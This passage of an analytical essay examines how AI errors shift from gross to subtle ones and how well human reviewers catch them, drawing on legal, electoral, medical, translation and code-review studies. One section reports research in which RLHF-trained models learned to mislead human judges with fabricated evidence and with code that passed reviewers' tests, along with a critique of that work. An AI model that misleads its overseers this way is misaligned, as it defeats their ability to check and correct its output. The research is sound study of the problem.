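| Fault in the filing | 5 entries, April to June 2023 | 50 entries, 4 to 17 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case, law or document | 5 | 39 |
| False quotation | 1 | 15 |
| Misdescribed source | 3 | 21 |

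Invented material was still the most common fault in late 2025. *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports the same ranking for 719 entries up to December 2025. But only 18 of the 50 November decisions involved invented material alone. Five early entries are too few to establish a trend, though at least one court has seen a change. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, said in a February 2026 opinion that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

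The number of new cases has started to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by then. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. The latest figures may still rise as he learns of more decisions, and courts usually rule some time after a filing, so the decline partly reflects the tools people used months earlier. The figures also combine all kinds of fault, so they do not show whether invented cases fell faster than other faults.

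A more basic problem is that the database contains only errors that someone caught and a court reported, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out. Counts of reported decisions also differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 cases from the United States, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797, respectively.

Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch and prove. A judge's clerk can search for a case and report that it does not exist. Someone has to read a real case to show that a lawyer has misdescribed it, and the lawyer can reply that the passage is open to interpretation. Lawyers also misdescribed cases long before AI, so a court has less reason to blame a chatbot for that kind of error.

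This difference can make the rarer error look more common. Suppose a set of filings contains 100 invented cases and 400 misdescribed ones, and courts catch and report half of the invented cases but only 5% of the misdescribed ones. The database would then show 50 invented cases and 20 misdescribed ones. Invented cases would make up 71% of the recorded errors but only 20% of all the errors in the filings.

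Tests of the AI systems themselves avoid this problem. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT to write 92 legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the early models' citations were to cases that did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates exclude citations to real cases that failed to support the argument.

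Legal research tools search a database of real cases before they answer, which should make them less likely to invent things. Yet *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test in which earlier versions of these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives an example of how such a tool might err. When asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, it might reply that the state's courts disagree and cite a case that does not say what the tool claims.

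Other errors involve no false statement about a case. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a test that the legal AI company Harvey ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that a real, correctly quoted opinion may still lack authority, since a dissenting judge's opinion does not establish what the law is.

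A careless correction can turn a gross error into a subtle one. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the other side's lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the same false descriptions of the cases. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another case, in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

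Invented cases are clearly the most common error in the published decisions. Misdescribed cases and poor arguments are probably more common by now in the filings themselves, but confirming that would require checking a random sample of filings, including those nobody challenged.

### News and civic answers

A person who asks a chatbot how to vote usually does not know the answer, so almost any plausible mistake is subtle to them. An election official would recognise many of the same mistakes immediately.

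Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reports that about 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), says that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

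In one of these errors, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Unlike the water report's 31 June, a wrong deadline can be an ordinary date. A voter who trusts it may not discover the mistake until it is too late to register.

Error rates varied widely among the chatbots. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. The 14% average therefore depends on which chatbots the researchers include, and it would change if they weighted each by its number of users.

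Absurd answers were easier to find in earlier tests. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Proof News and AI Democracy Projects, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 2 told testers Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. Even then, the report emphasised the cumulative effect of hundreds of small mistakes and plausible guesses. About half of the answers in that test were inaccurate, but the questions and judges were different, so the drop to 14% does not measure progress.

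An answer about the news can mislead without containing a false sentence. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked chatbots about false narratives, which the chatbots correctly debunked about three-quarters of the time. In the other quarter, a chatbot may have endorsed the propaganda, or it may have only described a claim without mentioning that it is false, which is an omission.

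Wrong attribution is a particular risk when journalists use AI to write. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 15 of 53 newsletter posts by Vandermeersch, an experienced journalist, contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. Vandermeersch had worked from AI summaries of reports and presented the summaries' wording as what people had said. The article's writer was among those quoted and knew that the words were not theirs. Most readers lacked that knowledge, so a false quotation would be hard for them to detect, especially if it resembled something the person might have said.

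For voting questions, the errors that matter now seem to be mainly wrong or outdated details. Weaker evidence on news suggests that missing context and wrong attribution are common, but these tests do not count each kind of error in the same set of answers, so their results can't be used to rank the errors.

### Research references

Invented references are the only kind of citation error in research that has been counted on a very large scale. Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. The fakes disproportionately credited already prominent scholars, which may make them harder to notice, because readers have little reason to suspect a familiar name on a suitable topic.

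As in the court database, the error with the best statistics is the one that is easiest to establish. An audit of this size is feasible because a program can search for a title. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it requires someone to read both and decide, for example, whether "suggests" in the source justifies "shows" in the citation.

Even a low rate of misdescription would be enough to put misdescribed sources ahead of invented references, which are estimated at 0.27% for biomedical articles. If AI led authors to misdescribe 1% of real sources, a hypothetical but modest figure, those errors would outnumber invented references by nearly four to one. Authors also misdescribed sources before AI, so a fair count would have to exclude the mistakes they would have made without it.

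The audit does not give an error rate for today's models either. It covers posted or published papers, from which authors had already removed some of the fake references, and many of the 2025 papers involved models that are now out of date. The closest comparable figure for a fairly recent model is 6.57% for GPT-5.1, but that is for court cases, and the rate for scientific papers could be quite different. So invented references are the best-documented error in AI-assisted research, but whether they are the most common is still unknown.

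## Do gross errors disappear first as AI improves, and what does that do to review?

Few comparisons of older and newer AI systems record what reviewers did with the errors, but some in machine translation do. In 2016 Google launched a neural translation system that produced much more fluent translations than its statistical one. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared how well students corrected the output of each.

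Both groups edited a Japanese translation of the same 486-word passage about Steve Jobs from the English Wikipedia. In the 2014 experiment, 43 students edited the statistical version, and in the later one, 28 students edited a neural version from June 2017.

| | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the raw translation | 43 | 27 |
| Major errors | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 (77.7%) | 6.8 (68%) |
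| Major errors left in the final text | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students who edited the neural translation ended up with fewer than half as many major errors as those who edited the statistical one, although they corrected a smaller share of the major errors in the machine output. Yamada attributes the lower share to the kind of error. The statistical system left words untranslated and made mistakes in syntax and particles, which people easily notice. The neural system's errors were more like the students' own, mostly fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. For example, "Gil Amelio turned to NeXT Computer" became a natural Japanese sentence saying that Amelio moved there, and most students didn't correct it.

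That sentence and one other caused the most trouble in both experiments. The neural system had better translations of two more sentences that many students had trouble with in 2014, and these no longer caused problems. So the correction rate could have fallen because some easier errors had gone, without any error becoming harder to find. Some students also noticed an error but could not fix it. In the other sentence, where Jobs "became a member" of *Toy Story* instead of receiving a credit, some students changed the verb to "invested money", which was also wrong.

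The drop in the correction rate from 77.7% to 68% is weak evidence on its own. The students came from different universities, years apart, and all edited a single text. The neural version had only ten major errors, so if each student corrected one more or one fewer, the rate would move by ten points. Yamada calls the later rate poorer in the abstract but reports no significant difference in the conclusion. The number of errors left uncorrected fell by half, which is a much larger change.

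### From no answer to a wrong answer

Early language models often failed in a way that nobody could miss, by producing text that did not answer the question. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, traced what happened to such failures in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models did sums, unscrambled words, answered questions about geography and science, and reformatted text. The researchers classed each response as correct, wrong or avoidant, which covered refusals as well as text that made no sense as an answer. They then calculated:

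share of failures that are wrong answers = wrong ÷ (wrong + avoidant)

Suppose an early model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong. Wrong answers then make up 20 of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 33%. If a later model answers 60 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 38 wrong, that share rises to 95%. The later model is more accurate, but its user sees almost twice as many wrong answers and gets hardly any warning from refusals.

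Zhou and colleagues found this kind of shift as developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions. By GPT-4, the models had almost stopped avoiding questions. They also didn't avoid difficult questions much more often than easy ones, so users could learn little from a confident answer about whether the model could handle the question.

Models kept making errors on easy questions as they improved. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions. GPT-4's almost perfect results on easy science questions were an exception.

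In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. Easy sums and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which the models made few errors and people accepted few of those errors. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, but a wrong answer about the largest city within 98 km of Altea can look plausible because it is still the name of a city. People could tell which questions were difficult, but they did not reject answers to those questions more often. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have done better in their own subjects.

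The models in the study date from 2020 to 2023, before reasoning models and routine use of tools. At least one of the trends has since reversed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and reports a hallucination rate, which is essentially the share of failures that the study measured. In its *All evaluations*, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, meaning that it nearly always declines to answer when it does not have the right answer. In November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than incorrect ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

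A reviewer can see and fill the gap left by an "I don't know" answer, so this reversal makes review easier. But not every leading model behaves like Gemini. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, yet it is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

AI models still fail at easy tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting faces or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. In *BrainBench* (2026), all eight models got three of 100 supposedly trivial questions wrong every time, and none failed on ten others. The researchers had no human scores, so the questions may not all be trivial.

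Models also have difficulty with different things than people do. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models outperformed five French speakers on the trivia topics that were easiest for the models. On the models' worst topics, the speakers did better, and their scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models scored close to random guessing even on beginner questions.

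An error on an easy task can be subtle. If a model says there are seven loops in a picture of six, the number looks plausible until someone counts them. Since counting is easy for people, a reviewer may assume it is easy for the model and not check. The evidence only partly supports the claim that gross errors disappear first. Garbled text and non-answers have become much rarer, but models still make absurd mistakes, and it is hard to predict where.

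### Training on human approval

One reason to expect gross errors to disappear first is that developers train models partly on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Training then adjusts the main model to give answers with higher predicted ratings.

Suppose raters approve 93% of correct answers, 70% of answers with a subtle error and 10% of answers with a gross one. A model that replaces a gross error with a subtle one gains 60 percentage points of approval. Replacing the subtle error with a correct answer gains only another 23, and is usually harder. Training on their approval therefore discourages the errors raters notice much more strongly than the ones they miss.

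Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

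The researchers compared the same questions before and after training, using only those that the model got wrong both times. They report how often people accepted the wrong output. Subtracting that figure from 100% gives the catch rate:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with ratings of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories, with general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
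| Programs, with the two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their output more often. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the increase in approvals.

The errors had changed. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence. Faulty programs from the untrained programming model usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but those from the trained model could pass all of the reviewer's tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's version passed 58.3%.

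Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and described serious problems with it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR). The training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model received no story. The main model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not assess whether its answers were correct.

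Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, but used a newer model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the gain came from seeing the full story. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two models. In the programming experiment, the software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

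The objection greatly weakens the table as a guide to how much ordinary training lowers catch rates. Wen and colleagues' human judges did accept more of the trained models' errors, but the training was unusually likely to produce that result. When a model can learn the right answer, training for approval rewards it for doing so, as in the made-up figures above. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they think it could matter more in future models. Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that the reward is the problem, because models rewarded for correct answers misled people far less often.

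*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers further evidence of the incentive. After RLHF, over 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. But the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These measures describe the model's writing and don't show how many errors a reviewer would miss.

### When a lower catch rate is good news

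A change in the mix of errors, whatever its cause, affects the overall catch rate even if reviewers work as before. Suppose an AI system makes 80 gross errors and 20 subtle ones in a batch of drafts, and a newer system makes 4 gross errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the gross errors and 30% of the subtle ones from either system.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Gross errors: present, caught | 80, 72 | 4, 3.6 |
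| Subtle errors: present, caught | 20, 6 | 10, 3 |
| All errors: present, caught | 100, 78 | 14, 6.6 |
| Overall catch rate | 78% | 47% |
| Errors that escape | 22 | 7.4 |

The overall catch rate falls from 78% to 47%, but the number of escaped errors falls by two thirds. A manager who saw only one of these figures might conclude that the reviewers had become careless, or credit them with a drop in escaped errors that came entirely from the AI system. To judge the reviewers, the manager would need a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

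Review also contributes less than it did. The newer system's drafts contain 14 errors before review, fewer than the 22 left in the older system's drafts after review. Reviewers reading the same amount of text now find 6.6 errors instead of 78, so each error they find takes almost twelve times as much reading. Of the errors they miss, 95% are subtle, up from 64%.

The number of escaped errors falls only if people don't start using the system much more. At three times the volume, about 22 errors would again escape, although spread over three times as many drafts. Yamada's figures have the same pattern as the table, with a lower correction rate and a better final text.

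### Missing what rarely appears

The calculation assumed that reviewers remain as good at finding each kind of error, but people can get worse at finding something because it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans and mammograms.

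Professionals also miss rare problems. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that mixed 50 cases of cancer and 50 healthy ones into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the usual rate as three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Invented references are about as rare in biomedical articles.

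*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before they reported one (a higher threshold, in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell targets from everything else (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. The shift in threshold was very large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished.

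If sensitivity stayed the same, Wolfe's figures imply that the threshold rose by about 0.95. For the reviewer in the earlier example, the threshold would rise from 1.5 to 2.45. The reviewer would then catch 71% of gross errors instead of 93%, and 7% of subtle errors instead of 31%. The drop is larger for subtle errors because few of them had raised suspicion far above the old threshold. The reviewer would miss about 10 of the newer system's 14 errors instead of 7.4, which is still fewer than half of the older system's 22.

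The size of the effect in reviewing text is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, but reviewers of AI drafts rarely learn what they missed. In some classification tasks without such feedback, people instead broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. Reviewers who did that would start marking trivial faults as errors.

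A higher threshold may not be the whole explanation either. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. A reviewer whose mind has wandered isn't examining the passage, so even a gross error can get through.

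One kind of error can also become rare while others stay common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An editor who often corrects unit conversions may therefore keep catching those errors but start to miss rarer ones, such as impossible dates.

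### Gross errors as warnings

A gross error can help a reviewer find subtle ones. In the water report, an editor who noticed the date 31 June would have good reason to question the rest of the draft, and might open the trial cited for the 97% figure. If the AI system stopped writing impossible dates, the draft would still cite the wrong trial, but the editor would have less reason to check it.

Two laboratory experiments published in 2006 support this. People searched for targets using an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. When it failed on easy cases, people lost trust in it and disagreed with it more on the difficult cases too. Disagreeing more isn't always an advantage, because the aid may be right about the difficult cases. But a reviewer who disagrees with a draft can usually check before changing it.

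Failures also seem to affect people more than successes do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people run a simulated system with an aid that diagnosed faults. A failure by the aid changed people's trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. When an AI system stops making obvious mistakes, its reviewers therefore lose some of the experiences that do most to keep them alert.

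Bayes' rule shows how much a reviewer can learn from the absence of gross errors:

P(subtle error | no gross error) = P(subtle error) × P(no gross error | subtle error) ÷ P(no gross error)

Suppose 30% of an older system's drafts contain a subtle error. Gross errors appear in 80% of those drafts and in 10% of the others, perhaps because a confusing source causes both kinds of mistake. For a draft without a gross error, the chance of a subtle one is:

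0.30 × 0.20 ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 9%

A clean surface is good evidence here, since it reduces the risk from 30% to 9%. Now suppose a newer system puts subtle errors in only 15% of its drafts, and gross errors appear in 4% of those and 1% of the others. The chance becomes:

0.15 × 0.96 ÷ (0.15 × 0.96 + 0.85 × 0.99) ≈ 14.6%

Nearly every draft from the newer system is free of gross errors, so a reviewer learns little from their absence about the risk of subtle ones. Although the newer system is twice as reliable overall, a clean draft from it is more likely to contain a subtle error than a clean draft from the older system. A reviewer who learned to trust the older system's clean drafts would trust the newer system's too much.

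A gross error in a draft from the newer system would still be a useful warning, since it would raise the chance of a subtle error from 15% to about 41%. But only about one draft in 70 would contain a gross error. The example assumes that gross and subtle errors tend to occur in the same drafts. If they were unrelated, the absence of gross errors would have given the reviewer no information about subtle ones, even with the older system.

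A well-supported opening can mislead reviewers in a similar way. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how often models made unsupported claims at different points in long answers. In one test, the rate for the smallest Qwen3 model rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end. For the largest one tested, with 32 billion parameters, it rose from 11% to about 28%. The larger model was more reliable throughout, but a reader who checked only its first few claims would greatly underestimate how many of the later ones were unsupported.

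## Does review remove mainly the errors that matter least?

As AI systems improve, fewer errors may escape review, but a larger share of those that do will be subtle. How worrying this is depends on how severe the subtle errors are. Many people suspect that reviewers remove the absurd errors, which would have misled no one, and miss the plausible ones that readers will act on.

### When the suspicion is right

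The harm left after review is a sum over the kinds of error in a draft:

harm left = sum of (number × severity × (1 − catch rate))

Suppose a batch of drafts contains 60 gross errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, which they catch 30% of the time. The reviewers remove 54 gross errors and 12 subtle ones, or 66% of the total. The share of the harm they prevent depends on how much harm each kind of error would have done.

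| | Harm before review | Harm removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally severe | 60 + 40 = 100 | 54 + 12 = 66 | 66% |
| A subtle error does three times the harm | 60 + 120 = 180 | 54 + 36 = 90 | 50% |
| A gross error does three times the harm | 180 + 40 = 220 | 162 + 12 = 174 | 79% |

The reviewers do the same work in every row, and about four in five of the errors they remove are gross. Gross errors matter least in the second row and most in the third.

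The share of harm removed is an average catch rate in which each error is weighted by its severity. It is lower than the ordinary catch rate only if more severe errors tend to be harder to catch. So showing that reviewers miss subtle errors isn't enough, because the errors they miss must also be worse, on average, than the ones they find.

A stronger suspicion is that review leaves most of the harm in place. With these numbers, this is true only if a subtle error does more than three times as much harm as a gross one. For the newer AI system in the last section's example, which made 4 gross errors and 10 subtle ones, it would be true even if all the errors were equally severe.

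### Dictated medical notes before and after review

To test whether review removes mainly the errors that matter least, researchers need to know how severe each error was and whether reviewers removed it. Medicine has some records of both. Research on code review mostly counts what reviewers found and leaves out the errors they missed. For court filings, news and voting information, there are arguments but little data.

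The best data come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). This study is the source of the statement in *For the record* that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those percentages are shares of notes, not of errors. Before review, 138 of the 217 notes had at least one clinically significant error, and afterwards 17 did. A note that had ten such errors before review and one afterwards would therefore be counted the same way both times.

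Physicians at two American health-care organisations dictated the notes in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers played each recording repeatedly at different speeds to make their own transcript, then compared all three versions with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's future care, even indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. In one example, the physician said a bile duct was obstructed, but the software inserted the word "no".

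| Version of the notes | Clinically significant errors | Other errors | Significant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 468 | 7,693 | 5.7% |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 420 | 8.9% |
| Signed by the physician | 21 | 307 | 6.4% |

Over both stages, review removed 95.5% of the significant errors in these notes and 96.0% of the others, so it did not remove mainly the errors that matter least. Because the two rates are nearly equal, review removed about 96% of the harm, however much weight serious errors get.

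The two stages of review showed opposite patterns, though. Transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors and 95% of the others, which slightly fits the expectation that review mainly removes the errors that matter least. Physicians then removed 49% of the significant errors that remained but only 27% of the others. That makes sense, since a physician knows the patient and has more reason to correct a wrong drug than a wrong preposition.

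The finding that physicians removed a larger share of serious errors than of minor ones is less certain than it looks. They had only 41 serious errors to find, and one of the paper's tables lists 239 errors in office notes after the transcriptionists' edits, while another lists 128. The totals match 128, but if 239 were right, physicians would have removed 42% of the minor errors, and the difference would nearly disappear. The counts are also net, so an error that a reviewer introduced cancels out one that a reviewer removed.

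Sorting the errors by topic is misleading because an error's topic is a poor guide to its severity. Errors in clinical information, such as drugs and diagnoses, survived review almost twice as often as errors in ordinary English, and rose from 15.8% of all errors in the software's version to 25.9% in the signed notes. But most of them would not have changed how anyone understood the note.

Both gross and subtle errors survived review. In one signed note, an order for the opioid oxycodone had lost the abbreviation PRN ("as needed"), leaving an instruction to take it every four hours, which looks like any other prescription. Another signed note mentioned a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass". Sixteen signed notes still contained the highly visible question marks that a transcriptionist had left where the recording was unintelligible, and in three of these the missing word was clinically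 significant.

The 96% probably doesn't apply to AI scribes. Transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct the text, made nearly all the corrections. An AI scribe's draft normally goes straight to the clinician, and the physicians in this study removed only about half of the significant errors they received. They might have removed a larger share from the software's raw text, because the transcriptionists had already corrected most of the errors that were easy to catch.

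### How severe are the errors in AI-drafted notes?

The physicians who assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes also rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 5. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that most ratings were from 1 to 3 (mild to moderate). The physicians gave a 4 or 5, meaning potentially serious harm if nobody corrected the draft, to 7 of the 64 notes with an omission and 9 of the 41 with invented content.

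*For the record* also found that 44% of invented sentences but only 16.7% of omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Omissions may be harder to notice than invented sentences, but they seem less severe on average. If review removed mainly the errors that matter least, we would expect the harder-to-notice errors to be more severe.

Omissions could do more harm in total than inventions, even though each one tends to do less. In that research, omissions probably outnumbered inventions by more than two to one. If the ratio was above about 2.6, there were also more serious omissions than serious inventions.

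None of these ratings can show whether physicians miss the worst errors. In the study of 356 notes, physicians could rate only the problems they noticed. The errors they overlooked could have been more or less severe, on average, than the ones they rated.

Clinicians do correct some serious errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes changes to drug names, dosing frequency and the side of the body, though it doesn't count the errors that remained. The radiologists in Shen and colleagues' experiment caught a larger share of left-right confusions than of wrong dates, units, numbering and punctuation. Confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side, so this is mild evidence that reviewers are more likely to catch serious errors. But it rests on few examples, and a wrong unit can be dangerous too.

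### What code reviewers comment on

Code review seems to support the suspicion better. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) sorted the findings of nine reviews at a software company and 23 by groups of students. About 75% of the findings did not affect what the program did, but concerned maintainability, meaning how easily other programmers could understand or change the code. These included unclear names, missing comments and misplaced functions.

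In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) studied the changes programmers made during review rather than reviewers' comments, which programmers can ignore. They considered more than 30 projects that claimed to review code, but only two reviewed every change. They classified more than 1,400 changes from those two projects, and the share that concerned maintainability ranged from 69% to 81% across samples. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli found that developers at Microsoft review code mainly to find defects, but that reviews are less about defects than the developers expect.

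It is tempting to conclude that reviewers are bad at finding bugs, but they can report only what is there, and the programmers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had already tested their code. Two made-up cases illustrate the problem:

| | Bugs: present, caught | Maintainability faults: present, caught | Share of findings about maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 30% of both | 100, 30 | 300, 90 | 75% |
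| Reviewers catch 75% of bugs and 15% of other faults | 40, 30 | 600, 90 | 75% |

The findings are the same in both cases, but in the second, reviewers are five times as likely to catch a bug as a maintainability fault. A 75% share can therefore occur even when review strongly favours the errors that matter most.

Maintainability faults aren't always minor or easy to see. Only about 10% of those in the 2009 study concerned layout, and at the company more than half concerned the structure of the code. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same thing but differed in structure. Adding features to the one with the worse structure took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. Beller and colleagues treated changes to a program's behaviour as more severe, which is reasonable, but neither study measured harm. In 2009, Mäntylä and Lassenius knew of no research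 that linked a defect's type to its severity.

Human comments on AI-written code have a similar mix. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) classified 340 comments by developers on pull requests from coding agents. Of the comments by each project's main contributors, 52.8% were about maintainability and 24.9% were about the program's behaviour. For other developers, the figures were 59.3% and 18.3%. The sample included only accepted pull requests, so it leaves out any that reviewers rejected for a serious bug.

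Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, got a different result. Of the 19,007 comments they studied on agents' pull requests, 38.5% were about whether the code worked correctly and how it implemented its features, which was the largest theme. The difference may come partly from the definition, because this theme also covers suggestions for a better approach, which other researchers would count as maintainability. Haider and Zimmermann also don't mention removing comments by AI reviewers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that, in projects with both human and agent pull requests, AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on the agents' pull requests.

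AI reviewers comment on different things from human reviewers. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), 75.9% of the reviews by an AI tool, CodeRabbit, concerned the program's behaviour. For human reviewers, the proportion is usually about a quarter. Developers rejected about 56% of CodeRabbit's reviews, whether or not they concerned behaviour, so many may have been false alarms.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) counted suggestions that included replacement code. Of the 25,673 made by people, 616 concerned a defect, compared with 33,019 of the 88,011 made by AI reviewers. Developers adopted 54% of the people's defect suggestions (roughly 330 fixes) and 17% of the AI reviewers' (roughly 5,500). The count of 616 probably understates how many bugs people found, because a reviewer can describe a bug in words and leave the code's author to write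 the fix. People may also leave bugs to the AI tools and comment more on maintainability, even if they are still as good at finding bugs.

Review comments can't show what reviewers missed in pull requests that have no comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which at least half of the pull requests, by agents and people alike, had no comments on specific lines. Liu and colleagues found that security issues stayed in projects more often than code smells. Their finding comes closer to testing whether review removes mainly minor errors, because it covers faults that people missed. It suggests that more serious faults survive more often, though not necessarily because of review.

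### Does being hard to see make an error more harmful?

The same error can look identical in two papers but be harmless in one and serious in the other. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* compares two papers that print 1.70 instead of 1.07. In one, the number is a chi-square statistic, a step in a significance test, and the misprint hardly matters. In the other, it is a relative risk, so something that raises the risk of a disease by 7% appears to raise it by 70%, and someone might use that number in a policy analysis. Peer reviewers seldom have the data, so they are unlikely to detect either misprint.

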